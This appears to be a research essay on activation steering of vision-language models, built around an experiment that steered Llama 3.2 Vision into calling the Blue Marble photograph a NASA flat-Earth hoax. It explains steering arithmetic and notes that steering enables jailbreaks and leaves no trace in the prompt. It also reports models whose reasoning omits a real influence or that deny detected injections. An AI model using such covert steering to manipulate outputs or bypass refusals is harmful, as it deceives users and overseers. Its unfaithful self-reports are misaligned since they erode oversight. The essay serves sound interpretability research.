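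A simple check would be to extract the vector from Llama 3.1 and add it to the matching blocks of Llama 3.2 Vision. If the answer about the Blue Marble becomes just as conspiracist, the vector doesn't require vision training. The experimenters could also replace the photograph with a written description. Similar answers would mean that the stance didn't depend on having a picture, though a shared concept would also produce similar answers.

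### The experiment that would tell

To tell whether a concept is shared between pictures and words or specific to text, researchers would have to learn a conspiracist vector from pictures alone. They would show the model pictures that do and don't express the stance, each with the same neutral question, and compute a vector from the difference in activations. They would then make a second vector from text and use each in place of the other.

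Choosing the pictures is the difficult part. The two groups would have to match in topic, as with the texts, and contain no readable words. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens covering printed text resemble the activations of those words, so a vector learned from captioned memes would really be a text vector. Suitable material might include drawings that show the same event either as an accident or as the work of hidden figures. The pictures should not show known politicians or celebrities, given the problem with the congressional portraits.

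The most informative swap would add the picture vector while the model answered a typed conspiracy questionnaire, such as the one by Bruder and colleagues, with no picture present. If the answers showed a conspiracist stance and not just gullibility, a vector learned only from pictures would have changed the stance of the model's writing. The table lists the main possible results.

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
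|---|---|
| A probe can't separate the two groups of pictures | The model doesn't read this stance from pictures, or the pictures don't express it clearly |
| The picture vector steers answers about pictures but not typed answers | Pictures and text have separate concepts |
| Both vectors work in both settings but point in different directions | The concept is partly shared, as emotions appear to be |
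| Both vectors work in both settings and point in nearly the same direction | Pictures and text share one direction |

Even the last result would need a further test, because two vectors can match without the model using them. Researchers would need to remove the shared direction and check whether the model became worse at recognising the stance in new pictures, as Xing and colleagues did for emotions. In Llama 3.2 Vision, they could also record the activations before and after each cross-attention layer. If conspiracist pictures moved the activations along the text vector at those layers, the stance would be coming from the picture itself.

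## Steering a model's account of a picture toward a stance

In the Blue Marble experiment, the stance came from the experimenters, who added it to the model's activations while the model wrote its answer. The operation is one line of arithmetic. At each steered block, for every token t:

- ãₜ = aₜ + εv

Here aₜ is the token's activation at the output of the block, v is the concept vector for that block, and ε is the steering coefficient. The next block receives ãₜ instead of aₜ. A positive coefficient strengthens the concept and a negative coefficient suppresses it. The program also steers each token the model has just written, so the steering lasts for the whole answer. Beaglehole and colleagues steered nearly every block. They left out the first block because including it made a good coefficient hard to find, as Davarmanesh and colleagues explain.

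### From a vector to a different word

We use the concept vector (0.6, 0.8) again, this time for a model that has written "This is a" and whose next word will be either "photograph" or "staged". After the last block, the final token's activation is (2, 0). The readout scores each word by taking the dot product of the activation with that word's vector. In this example, the vectors are (1, −1) for "photograph" and (0, 1) for "staged". To keep the example small, we steer only after the last block.

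| Coefficient | Steered activation | Score of "photograph" | Score of "staged" | Probability of "photograph" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | (2.3, 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 2 | (3.2, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | (4.4, 3.2) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.12 |

Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 2 − ε. The concept vector's dot product is −0.2 with the vector for "photograph" and 0.8 with the vector for "staged", so each unit of the coefficient moves the difference by one toward "staged".

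The effect also compounds over a long answer, because the model predicts each word using the words it has already written. Once it has written "staged by", for example, it is likely to name someone who did the staging.

### Too little and too much

At a coefficient of 0.5, the model would still write "photograph" about four times out of five. A program that always picks the most likely word would write it every time until the coefficient passed 2. A small coefficient can therefore change the activations without changing the text.

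Adding a third word, "secret", with the vector (−3, 3.5), shows what a large coefficient does. Its score is −6 + ε, so it has little effect at the coefficients in the table. But its score rises faster than that of "staged" as the coefficient grows, and at a coefficient of 40 it has a probability of 0.88. If the coefficient is large enough, "secret" has the highest score from any starting activation. Since the starting activation carries the question, the picture and the sentence so far, none of these then affects which word comes next, and the model writes "secret" repeatedly.

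Davarmanesh and colleagues chose their coefficients to span the useful range. In general, the smallest gave a different answer from the unsteered one, and the largest gave incomplete or incoherent text. For their two Llama rows below, they used the values from the original benchmark.

| Text model | Blocks steered | Coefficients tried |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 32 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | 2 to 80 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
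| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 to 48 | 6 to 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 to 64 | 15 to 21 |

The Qwen models needed much larger coefficients, most likely because their activation vectors are longer, so adding a vector of length one changes them proportionally less. The coefficient needed also depends on the number of steered blocks, because the additions accumulate. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered only some of the blocks, they tried coefficients of up to 4 in the small Llama model and up to 6 in Llama 3.3 70B.

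The top of the range is only about 12 percent above the bottom for the large Llama models, compared with 45 percent for the small model. Graded labels gave wider ranges, but the range for Llama 3.1 70B was still proportionally narrower than the small model's.

The right strength also differs between concepts. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered text models with features from sparse autoencoders. Using the same strength for every feature produced gibberish for some and was too weak for others. This is a reason to try several coefficients per concept, as the benchmark does.

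Text quality can suffer well before the output becomes gibberish. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering controlled these properties effectively, but high strengths made the summaries worse. A judge who checks only whether the concept is present will miss this decline in quality.

### The Blue Marble experiment

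The Blue Marble result appears in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published in *Science* on 19 February 2026. They used the largest version of Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters, with its weights stored at 4-bit precision, meaning that each weight is rounded to one of 16 levels. This reduces the memory needed for the weights from 180 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits to about 45, which fits on one large graphics processor. The rounding slightly changes the model's activations, but there is no obvious reason why it should create or remove a stance.

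The researchers then gave the model the photograph and asked it to explain the picture's origins. They added the conspiracy theorist vectors to the model's activations while it wrote its answer.

The question has a well-documented answer. The crew of Apollo 17 took the photograph in December 1972 on their way to the Moon. The steered model instead answered as a conspiracy theorist. In the answer that UC San Diego describes, the picture is the product of a NASA conspiracy to cover up that the Earth is flat. (UC San Diego calls the picture a satellite image, but this is almost certainly the same experiment.)

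This demonstration consists of one steered answer to one question about one photograph. MIT News, UC San Diego and ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* all describe the result, but none reports a success rate with pictures, how many coefficients or photographs the researchers tried, or what the model wrote about the Blue Marble without steering. Even if the researchers tried only once, a method that works 5 percent of the time could have produced this result. If they tried several times and chose the best answer, the true rate could be lower still.

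The demonstration shows that the effect is possible. An unsteered model is very unlikely to answer a plain question about this photograph by accusing NASA of hiding a flat Earth, so one such answer is good evidence that the vector caused it. But it doesn't show whether the same vector would work on a photograph of a bridge or a birthday party. The Blue Marble is an easy case because flat-Earth believers have written a great deal about NASA's pictures of the Earth. Because the model would have to generate a new conspiracy theory for a photograph that has none, such a photograph would be a better test of a stance.

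### What the researchers measured on text models

ScienceBlog reports that steering worked for about 63 percent of the 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 70B and about 80 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates come from tests of text models with typed questions.

The figure for Llama 3.1 70B is especially relevant because Meta built the 90-billion-parameter vision model on that text model. Meta very probably left the text weights unchanged. If so, steering the vision model without a picture should succeed about as often, apart from small effects of the rounding. Davarmanesh and colleagues later steered Llama 3.1 70B with vectors from better-chosen tokens and succeeded 83 percent of the time, and 90 percent for personas, the class closest to "conspiracy theorist". So the Blue Marble answer was probably not a rare success, although neither figure includes answers about pictures.

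In language models, the conspiracy theorist vector came entirely from English prompts but also worked in Chinese, according to ScienceBlog, so it can't consist only of a preference for certain English words, such as "cover-up". UC San Diego also reports that a steered model claimed the COVID vaccine was poisonous. If the same concept produced this answer and the one about NASA, it affected two unrelated subjects, as we would expect if the concept is a stance rather than the topic of a flat Earth. However, a general tendency to say false things would also explain both answers, and both subjects are popular with conspiracy theorists.

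The researchers also combined concepts by adding two vectors at once:

- ãₜ = aₜ + ε₁v₁ + ε₂v₂

ScienceBlog reports that one of the combinations was a conspiracy theorist and Shakespeare. If the two concept vectors, v₁ and v₂, are at right angles, adding one doesn't change the activation's projection onto the other, so the concepts should interfere little at first, though later blocks can still mix them. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles produces one 41 percent longer than either. That is a large increase for a model whose useful range of steering strengths is only 12 percent wide, so the experimenter may have to weaken both.

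Combining vectors could help to separate a stance from a tone. Suppose a model steered with both the conspiracy theorist vector and a vector for Elizabethan English accuses NASA in that style. The model would still be making the accusation after a complete change of tone, so the conspiracy theorist vector couldn't represent only a suspicious tone. Counting how often this happens would be more useful than a single example.

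### Other ways to steer a description

Khayatan and colleagues steer vision-language models with shift vectors, which come from comparing two versions of a model instead of two groups of prompts. They fine-tune a model so that it describes pictures in a certain way, give the same pictures to the original and the fine-tuned version, and subtract the activations. For a concept k, the shift vector is the average difference over the n examples in which that concept is active:

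- Δₖ = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation in the original model and bᵢ is the activation in the fine-tuned model. Adding Δₖ to the original model's activations imitates the effect of the fine-tuning without changing any weights. Khayatan and colleagues report that they can reconstruct most of the fine-tuned model's concepts from the original ones in this way.

They fine-tuned on three subsets of Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with many short descriptions of their parts. The subsets contained about 21,000 descriptions that mention colours, about 27,000 that mention places, and about 5,000 that express a sentiment. They chose the descriptions for each subset by keyword, so each resulting vector represents a subject the descriptions focus on, or at most a tone.

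Shift vectors have an advantage over the vector in the Blue Marble experiment because they come from a model that was processing pictures. To make one for a conspiracist stance, someone could fine-tune a model on conspiracist explanations of many ordinary photographs and compare it with the original. This would not require telling the model to play a role. The drawbacks are the work of writing thousands of explanations and the computing time for fine-tuning.

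SteerVLM replaces the fixed vector with a small module trained on pairs of prompts, one asking for the wanted behaviour and the other for its opposite. While the model writes, the module sets how much each number in each activation changes, so nobody has to choose a coefficient or a set of blocks by hand. This helps when only a narrow range of coefficients works. In its designers' tests, SteerVLM was better than earlier steering methods at producing the wanted behaviour and reducing hallucinations.

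They also made a dataset, Visual Narrative Intent Alignment (VNIA), for training and testing models to describe a picture with a given narrative intent. Of the data researchers have used to steer descriptions of pictures, this comes closest to a stance. But an intent belongs to a single text. A writer can describe one photograph to arouse suspicion and the next to sell holidays, while a speaker with a conspiracist stance would be suspicious about both.

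A trained module is also weaker evidence about what was already in the model, because if it makes the model describe pictures in a conspiracist way, that behaviour may come partly from the module. Shift vectors raise a similar doubt, because the fine-tuning may have created what they capture. The Blue Marble vector came from an unmodified model, which makes it more informative about the model but less useful as a tool.

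### Steering compared with asking for the stance

A much simpler way to get a conspiracist explanation of a photograph is to ask for one. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that his team's method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to." The narrower claim in the *Science* paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine*, is that steering improved the models' capabilities beyond what prompting achieved. According to UC San Diego, steering helped with tasks such as translating programs from Python to C++.

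In the largest comparison, however, prompting beat fine-tuning and every steering method. Difference in means and sparse autoencoders were far behind. The comparison comes from *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models. It uses a language model to generate training and test examples from short descriptions of concepts. A judge model scores each long answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on any of them scores zero.

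This doesn't settle the matter, because the experiments differ in several ways. *AXBENCH* tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the Blue Marble experiment, and steered a single block at a time. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering all the blocks worked best in a model of about that size. The scoring also differs. The 512-concept benchmark measures only whether the concept is present, using the best of several attempts. *AXBENCH* scores also drop for the incoherence that strong steering causes, so a vector that makes a model rant about NASA in broken sentences would pass the first test and do badly on the second.

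Braun and colleagues' results fall in between. Steering controlled the summaries more strongly than prompts did, but prompts preserved the quality of the text, and combining moderate steering with prompting gave the best balance. For pictures, Gan and colleagues report that their vectors for counting and spatial relations improved accuracy more than prompts did. That advantage may not extend to stances, because a prompt may be enough to make a model write like a conspiracy theorist, whereas counting is a skill that a model doesn't gain by being told to count carefully.

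These findings fit together if the better method depends on what stops the model from doing the task in the first place. If the model lacks a skill, or has it but doesn't apply it, an instruction may not help and a vector might. If the model refuses, a plain instruction fails by definition. Davarmanesh and colleagues give jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) as an example of what steering can do and prompting can't readily do. If the model can adopt a style or role and doesn't refuse to, an instruction should work at least as well as a vector.

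The conspiracist stance most likely belongs in the last group. If the training data resembled the benchmark's, the researchers made the vector from prompts that told the model to play a role. Those prompts could yield a useful vector only if the model already followed such instructions. The prompt "Explain the origins of this picture as a conspiracy theorist would" would therefore probably produce an answer very like the steered one. The model might add a warning that the theory is false, which steering could suppress, but this is a guess. None of the accounts of the experiment mentions a comparison between prompting and steering.

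The comparison would be easy to make. Experimenters could ask the same plain question about each of a few hundred photographs under four conditions: no intervention, an instruction to take the stance, the vector alone, and both together. Judges who didn't know the condition would mark each answer on whether it takes the stance, whether it addresses the picture, and how fluent it is. Their marks would also supply the missing success rate.

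Even if instructing the model works just as well, steering has other uses. An experimenter can raise the steering strength gradually, or subtract the vector to see whether the model becomes less conspiracist than usual. Unlike an instruction, the vector doesn't appear in the prompt, so someone who reads only the conversation can't tell why the model answered as it did. A vector that works also provides evidence about the model's internal activity, which a successful prompt doesn't, and that alone justifies steering in research on concepts.

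### Whether larger models are easier to steer

The *Science* paper reports that larger models were more steerable, and UC San Diego quotes the researchers as saying the same of newer models. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 70B but the same size, so the rise from 63 to 80 percent supports the claim about newer models. The 8-billion-parameter model provides the comparison for size. The table combines ScienceBlog's figures with those of Davarmanesh and colleagues, who used the same 512 concepts and scoring. All numbers are percentages.

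| How the vectors were made | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 49 | 63 | 80 |
| Token chosen by attention | 78 | 83 | 75 |
| Also with graded labels | 95 | 73 | 83 |
| Also with three times the prompts | not reported | 84 | 86 |

With the original method, success rises along the row. With graded labels, the smallest model does best by a wide margin, and the large models don't catch up even with three times as many training prompts. The newer model's advantage also disappears with ordinary labels when the token is chosen by attention. The original trend is real, but it seems to reflect how well one way of extracting vectors suited each model, so it doesn't show that a large model is easier to steer once it has a good vector.

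McKenzie and colleagues found behaviour that seems to contradict the original claim more directly. They gave five text models 38 requests for explanations, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and steered each answer toward something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote that it had made a mistake, started again, and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability, even though the steering was still on. The second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

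The judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the answering model openly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8 percent of all answers its last attempt was better than its first. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models improved in this way in less than 1 percent of answers. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate in Llama 3.3 70B, 3.6 percent, so the effect isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

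A model can correct an off-topic answer just from reading its own irrelevant text, so self-correction under steering doesn't show that the model detects the interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and had the same model continue them with the steering switched off. The model tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. These attempts succeeded about 95 percent of the time without steering and about half the time with it.

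What happens after the correction is harder to explain. The researchers compared three kinds of text that the model wrote under steering, scored for relevance:

- With nothing before it, the text scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, it scored 30.4.
- After the model had corrected itself, it scored 54.5.

An on-topic passage of the same length therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering. When the researchers switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, the model restarted its answer a quarter less often, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

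The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A model can be easy to push off course and still be better than others at noticing. McKenzie and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 on average, compared with about 90 without steering. Steering had therefore already succeeded by the time resistance could appear. The experiment measured how often a model then recovered explicitly in its response, which Llama 3.3 70B failed to do about 96 percent of the time.

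The 512-concept benchmark would also miss most recoveries. Its sample questions end with "Answer in 20 words or less", which leaves the model hardly any room to go wrong and start over. The questions are also open, such as where the model would go right now or what a fear would look like, so an answer that expresses the concept still answers the question and there is nothing to correct. The benchmark also steers nearly all of the model's blocks, which may be harder to counteract than the single block McKenzie and colleagues steered.

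Only one of the five models clearly showed the resistance, and it differs from the others in training as well as size, so size isn't established as the cause either. A simple instruction mattered more. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic, the share of answers in which it started over rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. McKenzie and colleagues do cite earlier research on Llama 2 in which steering became less effective as models grew.

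A blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a small test in which model size did seem to matter. The author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and tried to steer them to answer "owl" with a vector made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. Small models answered "owl" at some steering strengths. Larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no strength worked on them. Two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, showed the same trend in the three smaller models.

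The test is informal, and a vector from a single pair of words is about the weakest kind. The author also suspects that known facts are especially hard to override, perhaps because larger models recall them through more blocks. The origin of the Blue Marble photograph is also a known fact, yet a steered 90-billion-parameter model gave a false account of it. The vector in that case represented a kind of speaker who would deny the official account, rather than a particular falsehood, and the model's training text contains many such speakers talking about NASA. Steering toward a stance may be an easier way to produce a false statement than steering toward the statement itself. Experimenters could test this by steering the same vision-language model toward "flat" as opposed to "round" and comparing the strength at which its account of the photograph changes.

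## Whether steering changes what the model sees or only what it says

When the steered model blamed NASA for the Blue Marble, the vector may have changed what the model took from the photograph, or only the explanation it gave. Four things can change largely independently in an account of a picture, and the table gives an example of each for this photograph.

| What changes | Ordinary account | Changed account |
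|---|---|---|
| Objects and properties the model registers | The oceans are blue | The oceans are red |
| Part of the picture it attends to | Africa and Antarctica | The black sky around the Earth |
| Wording | "The photograph of the Earth" | "The so-called photograph of the Earth" |
| Claim about cause and origin | The crew of Apollo 17 took it | NASA made it in a studio |

In this section, a model registers a property if its activations carry information about the property and the model can use that information to answer questions. This is the closest thing to seeing that experimenters can measure. Attention is a borderline case, because a model that attends only to the black sky misses Africa but doesn't mistake it for something else.

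### Registered objects and properties

Steering can change the colour that a model reports for a real object. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made a model describe a red rose as blue. They computed vectors for six colours from drawings of single coloured shapes, by averaging the image tokens for one colour and subtracting the average over all colours. They then changed every image token h of a photograph:

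- h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

Here v_A is the vector for red and v_B is the vector for blue. The formula removes whatever red a token contains and adds the same amount of blue, so nobody has to choose a steering coefficient. If red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), the token (3, 1) becomes (0, 4). A token with no projection onto red stays the same.

Savietto and colleagues tried 300 such swaps on 60 photographs. Qwen2.5-VL 7B reported the new colour in 84.7 percent of cases, InternVL2.5 8B in 88.4 percent and Gemma 3 12B in 95.7 percent. Directions from trained probes worked in only 3.7 percent of cases in the Qwen and Gemma models, which is another example of directions that separate groups well being poor for steering.

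They changed the output of the image encoder before the language model had processed anything, and did not change the question. The language model therefore received, in effect, a different picture, so this is good evidence that what it registered changed. In a stricter test with several coloured shapes, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave its report of a third unchanged. Qwen did so in 78.1 percent of cases, Gemma in 75.3 percent and InternVL in 35.9 percent. Savietto and colleagues warn that the method is hard to extend to abstract attributes. A stance cannot be drawn as simply as a red square, which can be placed in any position.

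An edit can also change which object a caption names while keeping that object's details. An informal 2026 experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B took its directions from a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words become more likely, now or later in the answer, when an activation shifts slightly. Swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" turned a caption about a Dalmatian on grass into one about a cat with black and white spots. The spots could only have come from the picture. Swapping "car" for "plane" worked less well, because the new caption also mentioned a sky that wasn't in the photograph.

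However, captions are weak evidence of what a model sees. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) took 108 everyday photographs, chose an object absent from each, and steered Gemma-3-27B with a vector for that object. Without steering, no caption mentioned the object. When they added a vector made from pictures to the image tokens at block 21, 87 percent of the captions did. But when they asked the model whether the object was in the picture, the share of yes answers rose only from 7 percent to between 12 and 19 percent, and a random vector raised it about as much. So for at least two thirds of the photographs, the steered model mentioned the object in its caption but didn't confirm it was there when asked.

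Vectors made from text had a similar effect on captions at high strength. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added the vectors only to the tokens of the answer, so the image tokens didn't change. When the added vector was 20 percent as long as the activation, 5 percent of captions mentioned the absent object. When it was 40 percent as long, 42 percent did. A steered model can therefore describe something that isn't in the picture even though its representation of the picture hasn't changed.

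### The part of the picture that the model describes

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, changed the region that a model describes without adding anything to its activations. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked about each panel in turn. For each of the model's 1,152 attention heads, they computed a score:

- gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Aₖₖ is the head's total attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. A head scores high if it attends to the picture and its attention shifts to the panel the question is about. Gandikota and Bau took the 100 heads with the highest scores, just under 9 percent of the total, and forced their attention onto one panel while asking a general question about the strip. For one strip about a cat, the model then gave six answers to the same question, including that the cat was underwater and that it was exploring space.

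Across 500 new strips, a judge model matched the answer to the chosen panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. Redirecting random heads did no better than chance, and redirecting all the heads produced gibberish. The method also worked on photographs. With the 100 heads pointed at one object, the model named that object in 76.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.9 percent when other heads were pointed at it.

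When Gandikota and Bau switched the target every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but the content of the descriptions followed the redirected attention. This suggests that the structure of the text and the choice of region depend on different parts of the model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) supports this. Of the 32 heads it identifies as reading the chosen region, 23 are among Gandikota and Bau's 100, but none of its 16 language heads are.

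Not every model has such heads. Redirection reached 39 percent at most in two LLaVA models and 8 percent in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suspect that the heads form only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model. They didn't test Llama 3.2 Vision.

A stance could plausibly work through attention, since a suspicious viewer searches a picture for oddities and might, for example, focus on the lack of stars in the Blue Marble. Researchers could check this by recording where the gaze heads attend with and without a stance vector.

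### Wording and claims

Computer code is useful for measuring changes in wording because two programs can produce the same result in different ways. A recursive program calls itself, while an iterative one uses a loop. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a coding problem that either approach solves, along with a picture of a simple coloured symbol. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion in 20 attempts without a picture, but always used it when shown a red heart. Written descriptions of the symbols had little or no effect, and pictures of random noise had no effect on these two models.

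Pink shapes and hearts also made these two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro write more poetically and less professionally. Tartaglini and colleagues influenced the models through their input rather than their activations, but the results show that the form of an answer can change a great deal while the task stays the same.

There is much less evidence about claims of cause and origin. For pictures it consists mainly of the single answer about the Blue Marble.

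### Where stance steering probably acts

Nobody has measured which of the four things a stance vector changes, so the following is an inference. The conspiracy theorist vector probably changes the wording and the claims about origin, may also shift attention, and most likely does not change registered properties.

The answer about the Blue Marble suggests that the steered model still registered a round Earth in the picture. The answer was that NASA faked the picture to hide that the Earth is flat, which makes sense only if the picture shows a round Earth. If the vector had made the model register a flat Earth, the picture would have supported the theory, and there would have been no reason to call it fake.

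The design of Llama 3.2 Vision suggests the same conclusion, because steering its language model can't alter the encoder's vectors. In models where steering does reach the image tokens, a vector made from text may still have little effect there. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added text vectors for 150 concrete objects to the image tokens of Gemma-3-27B, and the model never reported the object at any block or strength they tried. At high strength, it detected a disturbance about as often as it did with random vectors.

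Emotions are a counterexample. Xing and colleagues changed the emotion that models reported for a face by adding text vectors to the image tokens. The two studies made their vectors differently, which may explain the conflict. Or it may be easier to change how a model interprets a face in the picture than to add an object that isn't there. A stance is more like an emotion than an object, so a stance vector might make a model register a politician's smile as sly, although a picture like the Blue Marble has no faces to reinterpret.

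Strong steering could also change what the model says is in a picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a blank grey picture, asked it to name the main object, and added a text vector while it wrote its answer. As the vector's length rose from 10 to 40 percent of the activation's, the share of answers that named the object the vector represented rose from 0 to 51 percent. A conspiracy theorist vector at high strength might likewise make the model report a nonexistent studio lamp in the corner of the photograph of the Earth.

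### A test that would decide it

Experimenters could test whether steering changes what the model sees by asking a steered model for the origin of a picture, along with neutral questions about colour, count and position. For a picture of the Earth, they could ask whether the oceans are blue or red, whether there is one globe or two, and whether the ice cap is at the top or the bottom. If the stance vector changes only the model's explanation, the neutral answers should stay correct.

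The Blue Marble is a poor picture for this test because a model can use general knowledge to answer that oceans are blue. The experimenters should recolour some pictures, as Du and colleagues did, and turn others upside down. They would also need a few hundred different photographs. With 300 photographs and 95 percent of answers correct, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a modest drop would be detectable.

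Each question should offer two answers, in both orders, because a yes/no question can hide what a model has registered. In the informal experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model answered yes for all 39 pictures when asked whether each contained an object, such as a lamp, that wasn't there. When it had to choose between the absent object and one that was there, it was right 75 times out of 78.

The experimenters would ask the same questions under several conditions:

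| Condition | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| No steering | How often the model makes mistakes anyway |
| Stance vector on all tokens | The overall effect |
| Random vector of the same length | How much of the effect is general damage |
| Instruction to answer as a conspiracy theorist | Whether playing a role has the same effect |
| Stance vector on text tokens only | Whether the effect needs a change to the image tokens |
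| Stance vector on image tokens only | Whether the vector alters the picture's representation |
| Stance vector with a blank picture | How much of the account comes from the question alone |

If the random vector makes the neutral answers worse by as much as the stance vector does, the steering is too strong. Errors that fit the stance, such as counting a second, hidden light source, would be more interesting. They could mean that the model represents the picture differently, or that it represents it correctly but gives a false answer. Probing the image tokens for the property in question would help distinguish these two cases.

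The most important comparison is between steering with the vector and instructing the model to play a role, because an actor playing a conspiracy theorist can still tell you that the sea in the picture is blue. If the vector and the instruction both change the origin story but not the neutral answers, they affect the same parts of the account, though perhaps through different mechanisms. If only the vector changes the neutral answers, it has an effect that role-playing doesn't.

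Qwen and Gemma models would be better subjects than Llama 3.2 Vision, whose language model has no image tokens to steer. The experiment by Xing and colleagues is a small precedent. Its question about a face's gender served as a neutral one, and the answers hardly changed.

Experimenters could also start steering only after the model has processed the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked for this point in Gemma-3-27B, where a picture of an object interferes with the model's ability to name an added concept. Replacing the image tokens with those of a grey picture from block 15 onward removed the interference. Replacing them from block 25 onward didn't, so the relevant information must have reached the text tokens between those blocks. If a vector added only after block 25 still produced the full conspiracist account, that account wouldn't depend on a changed reading of the picture.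 The point differs between models, though. Most of the gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B are in blocks 20 to 28 of 36, which is proportionally much later.

### Whether the model can report the influence

A user who suspects that something has influenced a model's explanation could ask the model about it, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Tartaglini and colleagues compared such reasoning with the measured effect of their symbols. When a symbol changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of using recursion by at least 10 percentage points, 71.5 percent of the model's reasoning texts described the symbol as irrelevant and 25 percent acknowledged it.

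This figure probably overstates the problem. Gemini used recursion 40 percent of the time without a picture, so with 20 answers per symbol, about half of all symbols with no effect would pass the 10-point threshold by chance. Also, if a symbol raises the rate by 30 points, most answers would have been the same without it, so the model may often be right to call it irrelevant.

The results for GPT-5.4 are harder to dismiss because it never used recursion without a picture, so any change is likely to be real. When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted symbols without drawing attention to them, some raised its use of recursion to as much as 50 percent, but its reasoning never mentioned the picture. When they told it to look at the picture, it wrongly gave the symbol as the reason for its choice in 74.7 percent of its reasoning texts for symbols that had no effect.

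The models were also poor at predicting a symbol's effect. Their answers about whether each of 288 symbols meant recursion or iteration correlated with the measured effects at only 0.22 to 0.31.

A steering vector, unlike a symbol, is not part of the input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test of whether a model can detect one. The experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, adds a concept vector in some trials, and asks whether the model detects a thought and what it is about. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes named the right concept before it had written anything that could have revealed it. This rules out the simplest explanation, which is that the model notices something odd in its own text. The same explanation does account for some of the self-correction under steering. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues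 put the success rate of the best Claude models at about 20 percent, with almost no false alarms.

Their own experiment is more relevant here because it used six models that accept pictures as input. With a blank grey picture, Gemma-3-27B named the added concept as an injected thought in 35 percent of trials. It reported an injected thought in 3 of 972 trials where no concept was added. As a control, they added the same vectors and asked for the first word that came to mind. The model gave the exact concept 3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they asked about thoughts, so ordinary steering can't explain the result. Where the comparison was possible, none of the other models did better than this kind of control. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61 percent of trials but almost never named the right concept.

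With an unrelated object in the picture, Gemma's success rate fell from 35 to 3 percent, which makes it less promising to ask a model about a steered account of a photograph. Asking about the injection before the picture reduced the success rate to zero. With one paraphrase of the prompt, the model reported injected thoughts for 93 percent of object pictures when nothing had been injected, typically naming an association such as "temptation" for an apple.

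A model's denial of an injection isn't reliable either. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections in its answers, although its activations showed clear signs of detecting them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Detection also varies with the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on the same Gemma model with text alone, and for 258 of them the model detected the injection less than 32 percent of the time.

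Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, 2026) reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He also says that only the leading AI companies can test the most plausible candidates. This seems fair, although the Gemma result held up under good controls.

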